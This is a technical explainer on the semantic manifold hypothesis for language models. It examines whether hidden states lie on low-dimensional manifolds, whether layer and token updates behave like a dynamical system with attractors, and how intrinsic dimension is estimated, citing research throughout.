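# Language Model Generation as a Trajectory on a Semantic Manifold

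## What does it mean to call generation a trajectory on a semantic manifold?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. For each prediction, it turns the text so far into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and changes them in stages. Each vector marks a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to the semantic manifold hypothesis, these points lie on or near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions, the semantic manifold, whose geometry encodes meaning. If so, a model traces a path, or trajectory, along this surface as it writes a paragraph.

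"Manifold" comes from geometry and "trajectory" from mechanics. The two terms imply different assumptions, and a model could satisfy some of them but not others.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of short words, word fragments and punctuation marks. In the sentence "The river bank flooded," we will assume that each word is one token. The model stores one vector, called the token embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives 4,096 numbers as a typical length. Training fixes these vectors, so "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about money or water.

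A transformer language model starts with a token's embedding, usually adds information about the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the current vector at that position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Because the layers add context, the hidden state at "bank" after "The river" differs from the one at "bank" after "The central", even though both start from the same embedding.

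To choose the next token, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The river bank", "flooded" might get a substantial probability and "sang" almost none. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Mabrok describes the choice as a kind of rounding, in which the space of hidden states divides into regions, one per token, and each token has the highest score inside its own region. The only new input to the next round is one token from a finite vocabulary, however much information the hidden state held.

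The representations of "bank" at successive layers form a trajectory across layers. If we instead fix one layer and track its representation at each new token as the text grows from "The" to "flooded", we get a trajectory across tokens.

### What makes a set of points a manifold

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near every point. The standard example is the "Swiss roll", a sheet curled into a spiral. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) used it to test a method for finding such surfaces. The roll sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates locate any point on the sheet. Two points on neighbouring turns of the spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The paper also uses pictures of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels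 and so a list of 4,096 brightness values. If only the pose and lighting vary, three numbers describe every picture: how far the head turns sideways, how far it tilts up or down, and the direction of the light.

Two crossing lines are not a manifold, because the crossing has four arms however far you zoom in, while every other point looks like part of a single line up close. A sheet with a thread glued to its edge is not a manifold either, because the sheet is two-dimensional and the thread is one-dimensional. Real data can have such shapes. Tenenbaum's method, applied to a thousand handwritten 2s, found thin tendrils sticking out of a thicker mass. Along each tendril, the digits had an increasingly exaggerated extra stroke.

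Another difficulty is that every data set is finite, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points without crossing itself. If the curve can bend as sharply as needed, every data set lies on a one-dimensional manifold. Saying that vectors lie on a manifold is therefore uninformative without limits on the manifold's dimension and how sharply it can bend.

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, supplied such limits. They allow only manifolds of dimension *d*, with volume at most *V* and reach at least *τ*. The reach is the largest distance from a manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. For a circle it equals the radius, since the centre is equally near to every point of the circle. For a Swiss roll it can't exceed half the gap between turns. A small reach means that the manifold either bends sharply or has two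 parts that almost touch. They ask whether some manifold within the limits has a mean squared distance from the data below a tolerance *ε*. Their algorithm shows either that such a manifold exists when the limits are loosened by a constant factor, or that none exists when they are tightened by the same factor.

The guarantee requires a number of data points that grows with *V*/*τ*<sup>*d*</sup>, roughly the number of patches of size *τ* needed to cover the manifold. With a volume of 1, a reach of 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that comes to ten billion, before counting the extra points needed for accuracy. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that the 2013 paper leaves out the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. They also warn against the usual substitute, running a manifold-fitting program and looking at the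 result, because such programs return some smooth shape for any input, even if that shape has an extreme curvature or dimension.

### The embedding table and the hidden states

The semantic manifold could be either of two sets of points, which people often conflate. One is the table of token embeddings. It is finite, and anyone with the model's weights can list it in full, so a finding about it covers every point. The other is the set of hidden states, which Mabrok defines, for a given layer, as every vector that the layer could produce at any position in any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different texts of just ten tokens, so researchers can only run the model on a sample of texts and measure the hidden states. Their findings may change with the choice of texts.

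The two sets also differ in structure. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of a model's hidden states during text generation, found that first-layer states were still close to the raw embeddings. Different tokens gave nearly perpendicular vectors, and a repeated token gave the same vector each time. In the last layer, after context had accumulated, the trajectories had an effective dimension far below the vectors' 1,536 dimensions.

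Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis for the embedding tables of four models, but their result does not automatically apply to hidden states. Mabrok accepts their finding and places the semantic manifold in the layers above the table. Yet the formal version of Mabrok's hypothesis also puts the token embeddings on a smooth low-dimensional manifold of their own. This avoids strictly contradicting the finding only because the hypothesis limits the manifold's dimension but not its curvature, so a contorted curve through all the embeddings would qualify. The same problem applies to hidden states, at least for a model that accepts texts up to some maximum length, since its possible hidden states, like its token embeddings, are finite in number. The argument therefore has to depend on the measurements of dimension and curvature.

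### The claims inside the phrase

Zhang and Dong (2025) stated the idea most explicitly for text generation in *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory* (DMET). They assume that the hidden state lies on a manifold of much lower dimension than the surrounding space, that generation follows a continuous path over that manifold, and that the path settles into one of several attracting regions, each a coherent semantic state.

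The assumption of few dimensions would be doubtful if estimates of intrinsic dimension kept rising as researchers added more text, or if they approached the number of components in the vectors. These estimates depend heavily on how dimension is measured. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that 40 directions capture about half of the variance in its reasoning trajectories. The paper presents this 40-dimensional space as a useful approximation, and the process need not stay strictly within it. Counting straight directions can also overstate the dimension, because a Swiss roll extends in three directions even though two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it.

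Even a reliable low estimate of dimension would not show that a set is a manifold. Two crossing lines, for example, have dimension one but do not form a manifold. A constant local dimension together with gentle bending would be evidence for a manifold, while a varying dimension, a crossing, or a sharp point would count against it.

A model computes its states one at a time, so no recording of them shows a continuous path, and some smooth curve will pass through any list of points. A testable version of the smoothness assumption is that successive states are much closer together than unrelated states, and that the direction of one step helps to predict the next. Steps as long as the distance between two randomly chosen states would count against it, as would a smoothness score that barely changed when someone shuffled the order of the states. The unit of time also matters. *A Statistical Physics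 of Language Model Reasoning* found that steps from token to token were noisy and mostly small, while steps from sentence to sentence were orders of magnitude larger.

An attractor is a set of states to which a system returns after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The direct test is to change a hidden state slightly, or swap a word early in the text, and check whether the later states return to where they would have been. A plot in which the states form clusters is much weaker evidence, because states can cluster without anything pulling them back after a disturbance. Disturbances that grow would count against the assumption, and *Chaos in reason* reports this kind of sensitivity in the last layer. This is evidence against a path that settles into one steady state, but it does not rule out attraction altogether, because in a chaotic system two trajectories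 can move apart while both remain on the same attracting set.

None of this follows from low dimension. A random walk on a sheet of paper stays in two dimensions, but it has no preferred direction and never settles. Conversely, a system could follow a strict law of motion through a space that it fills completely.

### Where the idea came from

The geometric part of the idea is older than large language models. In December 2000, *Science* published Tenenbaum's paper alongside Roweis and Saul's *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*. Both papers describe methods for manifold learning, the recovery of a few underlying coordinates from high-dimensional data. Tenenbaum's method links each point to its neighbours, measures the distance between points along the shortest chain of links, and draws a low-dimensional map that preserves those distances. Roweis and Saul's method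 expresses each point as a weighted mixture of its neighbours, then looks for low-dimensional positions in which the same weights still reconstruct each point from its neighbours.

In one example, they represented each of 5,000 words by its counts across 31,000 encyclopaedia articles and obtained a map on which words from similar contexts lay close together. They called this map a "continuous semantic space". Each word had one fixed place in it, rather like a token embedding.

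Motion came from a different literature. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered networks in which each layer adds an update to a running vector, as transformer layers do:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, \theta_t)$$

Here *h* is the vector, *f* the update and *θ* the layer's learned parameters. The equation has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation by computer, which repeatedly finds the current rate of change and takes a short step in that direction. Chen and colleagues credit work from 2017 with this observation. They built networks that replace the stack of layers with a differential equation and tried them on handwritten digits and artificial spirals. The index *t* in their equation counts layers, not words.

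Zhang and Dong combined the two strands and applied them to text generation. Others soon made related proposals, some specifically about reasoning. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) describes low-dimensional organisation as arising spontaneously while a model works through a problem, and reports that newer models converge on compact manifolds more consistently than older or weaker ones.

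### What proponents hope to explain, and what critics dispute

Zhang and Dong want to explain three failures: text that drifts off its subject, text that contradicts itself, and hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods. In the geometric picture, a failure is an event on the path, such as the state leaving the manifold or falling into the wrong attracting region. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, apply this picture to step-by-step solutions. They average the hidden states within each step and treat the first mistake as a sudden departure from the manifold of coherent transitions. If this worked reliably, one could locate an error from a single run of the model without checking the answer. They acknowledge that a detector relying on geometry alone will miss any error whose hidden states look just like those of correct reasoning.

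DMET's first assumption is that the hidden state is always on the manifold. If so, no failure can consist in leaving it, which conflicts with Zhang and Dong's concession that trajectories may leave the manifold in very long texts. A weaker assumption could explain failures, namely that states belonging to coherent text lie near the manifold and other states may not. But coherence must then be judged independently of the geometry, because otherwise "off the manifold" would just mean "bad text".

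Robinson and colleagues object that many AI papers, perhaps most, assume a manifold without testing for one, and they see no prior reason to expect token embeddings to form one. They also argue that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embedding table persist into a model's output. If they are right, applying the manifold hypothesis to hidden states instead of token embeddings does not fully avoid the problem.

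*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes generation as a random walk on a graph rather than a path through a smooth space. The graph is a network of discrete nodes, and each link has a probability of being followed from one node to the next. The walk mostly stays in the regions where most of the probability lies, and hallucinations are an ordinary outcome of the same process. If each node were a single token, the next step would depend only on the last token, so the nodes would have to represent whole stretches of text to account for earlier context.

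With that repair, the two pictures are compatible. A model's weights and the text so far determine every hidden state, and only the choice of the next token is random, so one can always redescribe the path of hidden states as a walk from text to longer text. The disagreement is over whether a few geometric coordinates and a simple law of motion predict what the model will do, or whether the next-token probabilities already account for everything that looks like a trajectory. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly (2026) argues for a trajectory level of explanation but judges that the evidence so far supports only its prerequisites. Kelly proposes distinguishing four competing accounts by measuring whether a model's resistance to disturbance is asymmetric.

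## In what sense is a language model a dynamical system?

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state must contain everything the rule needs. For a pendulum, angle and velocity together are enough, because two identical pendulums with the same angle and velocity will move the same way from then on. The angle alone is not enough, since a pendulum that points straight down may be at rest or swinging through at full speed.

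The update rule can be a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at every instant, or a map, which gives the next state from the current one. For example, the map that halves a number and adds 1 takes 10 to 6, then to 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, because nearby states move toward it. The map that doubles a number and subtracts 2 has the same fixed point, but it takes 2.01 to 2.02 and then to 2.04, so not every fixed point is an attractor. An attractor can also contain more than one state, such as a cycle that the system repeats.

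The Lyapunov exponent *λ* is the long-run average rate at which two infinitesimally close trajectories separate, so a small gap grows by a factor of about *e*<sup>*λt*</sup> over *t* steps. The halving map has an exponent of ln ½, about −0.69, and the doubling map has an exponent of ln 2, about 0.69. A chaotic system has a positive exponent even though its states stay within bounds.

Some systems also have a potential, a quantity *V* that works like height in a landscape. The state always moves in the direction in which *V* falls fastest, and it comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, which is an attractor. Such a system can't return to a state it has left, because *V* would have to rise again.

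Applying these terms to a transformer requires choosing what counts as the state and what counts as a step. *Chaos in reason* calls the trajectory across layers "vertical" and the trajectory across tokens "horizontal".

### Across layers: is each layer a step of a differential equation?

A transformer layer makes its update in two parts, as Csordás, Manning and Potts set out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025): attention comes first, then a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Together they give the kind of equation that Chen and colleagues studied, with the context as an extra input

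$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l, \text{context})$$

where the context is the set of vectors at earlier positions in the same layer. Every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. Layer 6 may move a vector that layer 5 leaves alone, which makes the idea of a fixed point much less useful here. A stack of a few dozen layers also has no long run over which to average a Lyapunov exponent. One can only measure how much a small difference grows between the bottom of the stack and the top.

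*A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) treats this equation as Euler's method with a step size of 1. Any list of vectors satisfies an equation of this form if *F* is just the difference between neighbours, so the resemblance proves little. The comparison matters only if a differential equation would predict nearly the same states, and Euler's method needs small steps for that. For the equation d*x*/d*s* = −*x*, starting from *x* = 1, the exact value at *s* = 1 is about 0.368. Ten Euler steps give 0.349, while a single step gives 0.

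Small steps are not sufficient, however. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) studies networks of *N* layers in which each layer adds 1/*N* times its update. It bounds the gap between the network's states and the solution of a differential equation that interpolates between its layers. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* if the layer functions vary gradually with depth, but otherwise it may not shrink at all as *N* grows.

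In one of their examples, the weights alternate between +1 and −1, and each layer adds its squared weight divided by *N*. Each of the *N* layers therefore adds 1/*N*, for a total of 1. In a differential equation whose weight moves continuously between +1 and −1, the weight must pass through values near zero, where it adds almost nothing, so the total is only ⅓. Adding layers makes each step smaller but leaves the gap at ⅔.

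An equation that switches to a new rule at every layer can avoid the problem. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) proves, under regularity assumptions, that a transformer with scaled-down updates stays close to such an equation. But an equation with a separate rule for every layer only restates the list of layers in another notation. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) requires the layers' parameters to approach a regular function of depth as models get deeper, so that the models approach one common flow. Sander and colleagues proved that training preserves this kind of smoothness when the layers are linear and start out close to one another, and the initial error is small. A transformer's layers are not linear, so whether trained language models have this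 smoothness has to be measured.

### Measurements of the layer steps

Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the running vector in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Part of the drop occurs because the running vector grows as layers add to it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update that can turn a short vector substantially hardly affects a long one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also found that the first few and final layers contributed much more than those between them.

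Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured angles instead of lengths, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly a right angle. The layers between them turned almost every token's state by similar, smaller amounts, which they matched to a reference profile of 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees, per layer. Turning a vector that far moves it by about 45% of its length. A step of that size hardly meets the requirement in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Li, 2026), a later account of DMET, that steps be much smaller than the state.

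Deeper Pythia models come closer to meeting the condition, because their middle layers turn the state by an angle that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. The condition on gradual change is met less well. Short successive steps along a smooth path point in nearly the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between neighbouring updates. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the state much on average.

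To find out how weak a correlation must be before it counts against smoothness, they trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When every layer of the teacher had its own random weights, so that its states moved much like a random walk, the trained networks made small, even updates in nearly perpendicular directions, as the language models had.

The effect of depth on prediction error provides a separate test of whether the layers approximate a smooth path. If *N* layers do so, the error at each layer is of order 1/*N*². Independent errors add up as in a random walk, so the total error is of order √*N*/*N*², or *N*<sup>−3/2</sup>. The loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts, grows with the square of the error, so the part that depends on depth should fall as 1/*N*³. If the network instead averages separate noisy estimates of the whole transformation, one from each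 layer, each contributes an error of order 1/*N*. The total error is then of order 1/√*N*, and this part of the loss falls only as 1/*N*. Doubling the depth would cut it eightfold in the smooth case but only halve it in the averaging case.

From about 200 training results for the Chinchilla family of models, Liu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which fits averaging far better than smooth motion. But their small networks had no attention, and a smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1 in those networks until training had converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern. Still, the update directions and the loss are both evidence against treating the middle layers as steps along a smooth path.

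The nearly linear relation between consecutive layers has also encouraged dynamical models of depth. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map takes the states of one layer almost exactly to those of the next, and bases its method on that approximation. But the change from one layer to the next need not be small, because a linear map can move a state far, as a 90-degree rotation does.

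The approximation also depends on whether one averages hidden states over contexts, because averaging removes much of the behaviour that depends on context. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) groups the positions in a corpus by their next token, such as "dog", and averages each group's hidden states at each layer. In Pythia-160M, a linear map plus a constant shift explained between 57% and 91% of the variation in how these averages changed from one layer to the next, depending on the layer. Allowing a nonlinear map added at most about 3 percentage points. The nonlinear share had a median of 17% for individual hidden states, compared with about 3% for the averages.

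Quemy also tested whether the layers move these averages as a potential would. One simple candidate for the potential is density. Each layer would then push states towards regions where many states already lie, and every step would point at least partly towards higher density. Only 48% of steps did, against 49% when Quemy paired each step with the density direction at a different token. Potentials fitted freely, one per layer, recovered 55% to 96% of the motion that a more flexible model explained. The remaining 4% to 45% was rotation, which no potential can produce. These figures describe averages reduced from 768 dimensions to 16, and a control experiment showed that the reduction alone could create up to 23% apparent rotation. The largest rotation shares exceed 23%, so a potential is at best part of the description across layers.

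### Across tokens: the last hidden state is not the full state

If we fix a layer and let the text grow, it is tempting to write the rule as

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the latest hidden state and *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the new token. A transformer doesn't compute its states this way. At every layer and position, it derives two vectors from the hidden state: a key, which later positions use to decide how relevant this position is, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The program stores both in a cache. When a new token arrives, each layer computes the new hidden state from the new token's own running vector and the cached keys and values of the earlier positions.

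Suppose one text begins "Anna lives in Paris" and another "Anna lives in Rome", and both continue with the same long description of a storm. By the end of the description, Anna's city no longer helps predict the next word, so the latest hidden states of the two texts could be nearly identical. If both texts then continue with "Anna's home city is", attention can retrieve the city from the cache, and the hidden states become different. Nearly identical hidden states followed by the same tokens can therefore lead to different ones, just as two pendulums at the same angle can swing in opposite directions.

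A final-layer hidden state influences the rest of the text only through the token sampled from it, because no later layer turns that state into keys and values. Csordás and colleagues found that direct influence on later positions is already weak well below the top layer. When they skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only, the computation at later positions barely changed, apart from the effect of a few layers at the very top. Each late-layer state therefore has little effect on the next except through the tokens, though a plot of these states along a text may look like a path.

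*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, different texts give different last-token hidden states with probability one, and that training preserves this property. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two texts with the same state. In exact arithmetic, the latest hidden state therefore identifies the whole text, and with it the contents of the cache, so the next hidden state is a function *F*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) of the latest state and the next token.

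But evaluating this function from *h*<sub>*t*</sub> alone would require recovering the entire text from a single vector and running the model again. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues uses the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last hidden state alone to future work. The theorem also does not prevent *F* from mapping nearly equal states to distant ones, as in Anna's case. A geometric theory needs nearby states to have similar futures, which the existence of *F* alone does not guarantee.

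The full state is the cache at every layer. The text so far is an equivalent description, because the model can recompute the cache from it. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, each token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache, so the text is more convenient for describing an ordinary run. An experimenter who alters a vector by hand needs the cache, because usually no text would produce the altered vector.

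Each new token enters this system as a discrete input. If the program always picks the most probable token, the present state determines the input, and the process is deterministic. If it samples, the input is partly random. Either way, a small change in the hidden state can leave the choice of token unchanged, or it can switch the token and change everything after it. The strict Lyapunov exponent does not capture such switches, because it measures the effect of vanishingly small disturbances, which change the most probable token only if two tokens are exactly tied.

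### How papers define the state

*Chaos in reason* defines the state as the whole window of recent hidden states and writes **H**<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(**H**<sub>*t*</sub>). At each step, the window drops its oldest vector and gains a new one, so its size stays fixed. This definition is workable when tokens are chosen deterministically. The paper then follows only the newest vector, a projection of the state that omits the earlier vectors in the window.

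Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) propose *ControlJEPA*, a method for training models towards straighter trajectories. They begin with *h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), in which the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next token. Their stability theory uses a broader equation, whose external input also includes the preceding hidden states. They call this equation "a representation of the dynamics, not a modelling assumption", which is fair, because some equation of this form fits any sequence when the whole past is available as an input. It does not imply that the latest state carries enough information to predict the next one.

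In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train the model so that the shorter equation becomes approximately true. They train a small network alongside the transformer to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token, and they penalise both networks for errors. They prove that if the transformer predicts each next token correctly and the small network predicts each next hidden state correctly, the hidden state becomes a "belief state", which contains everything in the past text that helps to predict the future text. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because attention can look up old tokens at any step. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same objective, with a small network that predicts the change in the hidden state.

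Teoh and colleagues tested the idea on taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state is the location and destination. Two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination should have the same continuation. A transformer with ordinary training always predicted legal turns in the basic test, but it gave identical continuations in only 65% of such cases. The added objective raised this to 71%, a modest improvement. The 65% result shows that accurate next-token prediction does not require a compact state.

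In ordinary text, the learned rule worked for short stretches. Teoh and colleagues let the small network run by itself to propose several tokens, which the full transformer then checked. In their best version, the transformer accepted an average of 4.9 proposed tokens at a time on books and 2.8 on code.

### What continuity can mean for a sequence of tokens

A model computes its states one at a time, so its trajectory can't be literally continuous. Across layers, one can still compare increasingly deep models to see whether the steps get smaller and the trajectories approach a common curve. This isn't possible across tokens, because a text has no intermediate steps between one token and the next.

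The update rule can be continuous even when time is discrete, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the next state. A transformer's internal calculations are continuous in this sense as long as the tokens stay the same, but choosing a token is not. Continuity also does not limit the length of the steps. For example, the map that sends *x* to −*x* is continuous, but it moves every nonzero state to the opposite side of zero.

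Zhang and colleagues test whether successive final-layer states are closer together than states from random points in the same text. They compare the average distance between successive states with the average after shuffling the states' order. Their stated assumption concerns small steps between layers, but this test measures steps between tokens, so a positive result would not confirm the assumption.

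The meaning of the shuffle comparison follows from a short calculation. Suppose the sequence is stationary, which means that its statistics don't change along the text. Let *μ* be the mean state and *σ*² the mean squared distance from it. The lag-one correlation *r* measures how much successive states agree in their departure from the mean:

$$r = \frac{E[(h_t-\mu)\cdot(h_{t+1}-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}$$

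Expanding the squared step gives

$$E\|h_{t+1}-h_t\|^2 = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

Shuffling a long sequence makes neighbours almost uncorrelated, so the same formula applies with *r* = 0 and gives 2*σ*². The root-mean-square step in the original order is therefore √(1−*r*) times the shuffled one. For *r* = 0.75, the factor is one half.

If a text's steps are half as long as the shuffled steps, this shows only that its lag-one correlation is 0.75. Consecutive words usually share a topic, a style and most of their context, so we should expect some positive correlation under almost any theory.

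A correlation of this size does not require a smooth path either. Suppose each new state is *r* = 0.75 times the last one, measured from the mean, plus fresh random noise. This process passes the shuffle test, because its steps are half as long as they are when the states are shuffled. But the correlation between successive steps is −(1−*r*)/2, or −0.125, so the path tends slightly to turn back on itself. On a finely sampled smooth curve, that correlation would be close to +1. The direction of successive steps is therefore a better test of smoothness than their length.

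### Why clusters are not attractors

Zhang and colleagues look for attractors by clustering the states of a trajectory and scoring how well the clusters separate. This score depends only on where the points lie, not on the order in which the system visited them. Points drawn independently from two separate clouds would score well, even though no point influences the next. In a text, states might cluster because some precede nouns and others precede verbs. Conversely, an attractor may have no clusters. For example, a system that settles into a steady circular motion leaves points spread evenly around a ring.

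If a language model has an attractor, the distance between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one should fall towards zero as the text grows, for disturbances in many directions. *Chaos in reason* carries out part of this test by adding random vectors of a fixed length to the prompt's embeddings and following the resulting runs.

In a transformer, the disturbance should go into the embeddings or a lower layer. Altering a final-layer hidden state can affect later states only by changing the sampled token, so a lack of divergence after such a change would prove nothing. Even then, the altered keys and values stay in the cache until they drop out of the window, because the model never rewrites those of earlier positions. Until they do, the full state can't recover completely, so recovery can only mean that the newest hidden states converge again.

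The result also depends on where the tokens come from. If the experimenter feeds both runs the same text, their states may converge just because they receive the same input. Similarly, two thermometers that start with different readings will agree after being carried through the same rooms, even though neither tends toward a particular temperature on its own. If each run generates its own tokens, a return is more informative, but the prompt is still in the cache and may be bringing the text back to its subject.

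Disturbances of different sizes can distinguish these explanations. If two clusters are the centres of two attracting regions, later states should return to the original cluster after a small push but end up in the other cluster after a push across the boundary. If the prompt determines the cluster instead, the states should return to the original one after either push.

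## How many dimensions do hidden states occupy?

A hidden state with 4,096 components could vary in 4,096 independent ways. For the manifold picture to hold, it must vary in far fewer, and most estimates for language models are in the tens. But different methods measure different things, and all of them can give a low number even when the data don't lie on a smooth surface.

### Counting directions

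Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance. If the hidden states lay on a flat 20-dimensional sheet, the first 20 components would account for all the variance.

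Real data rarely have such a clear cutoff, so the count depends on how much of the variance one wants to capture. For the reasoning trajectories mentioned earlier, capturing 90% would have required more than 40 directions. Bending can also inflate the count, as it does for the Swiss roll.

A few coordinates with very large variance can distort the count. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently, three with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. Those three hold 88% of the variance, so the data look almost three-dimensional. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would remove the effect. Distances between states also depend on how the coordinates are scaled, which matters for the methods that follow.

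### Counting neighbours

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a sheet the number quadruples, and in *d* dimensions it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*</sup>. One can therefore infer *d* from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius, even if the sheet is curved, as long as the neighbourhood is small enough to look flat.

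The Levina–Bickel estimator does this with the distances *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*k*</sub> from a point *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

Averaging over all points then gives a combined estimate. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the points have nearly constant density within the neighbourhood.

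TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", uses only the ratio *m* of the second-neighbour distance to the first-neighbour distance. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. If the density is constant, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it lies more than *m* times closer than the second neighbour is the volume of a ball *m* times smaller, divided by the volume of the whole ball, which is *m*<sup>−*d*</sup>. It follows that ln *m* has a mean of 1/*d*, so for *N* points

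$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln m_i}$$

If the mean of ln *m* is 0.05, the estimate is 20. The second neighbour is then typically only about 5% farther away than the first. A mean of 0.04 would give 25 and a mean of 0.06 about 17, so a one per cent shift in these distances noticeably changes the estimate.

A third estimator, GRIDE, generalises TwoNN. It compares each point's distances to two of its neighbours, one twice the rank of the other, such as the 32nd and 64th nearest. Researchers can choose how far from each point to look by changing the ranks.

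### Profiles across layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN mainly to transformers trained on proteins and images. They averaged the states over all positions, which gave one point per protein or image at each layer. In three sizes of the protein model ESM-2, the estimated dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. In image models, it peaked at 25 to 32. Before training, the largest image model's estimates were flat across layers, and the early peak appeared in the first part of training. In a preliminary look at a language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found a more complicated profile with three peaks.

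In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-token excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection through five language models with 32 layers each. They used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states at each layer. The estimates were on the order of ten, although each hidden state has 4,096 components. In four models, the estimated dimension rose to a pronounced peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

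When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the source texts, the dimension estimates stayed low in every layer. Shuffled text has fewer constraints than ordinary text, so we would expect it to give higher estimates if they measured the variety of the input. The peak must therefore depend on what the model computes from the input. Shuffling also preserves word frequencies, so a different mix of final words is unlikely to explain the result. However, the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they chose the scale, which sets the neighbourhood size, separately for each case. For Llama on Wikipedia text, they used a scale of 64 for ordinary text and 16 for shuffled text. Halving or doubling the scale changed their main estimates little, but these two scales differ by a factor of four.

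Untrained models had no peak in estimated dimension, and in Pythia the estimates grew and became more peaked during training. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak started in an earlier layer tended to predict the next token better (the rank correlation between starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). A higher peak also went with lower error, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 15 combinations came from only five models, so even the stronger correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with 15 different models.

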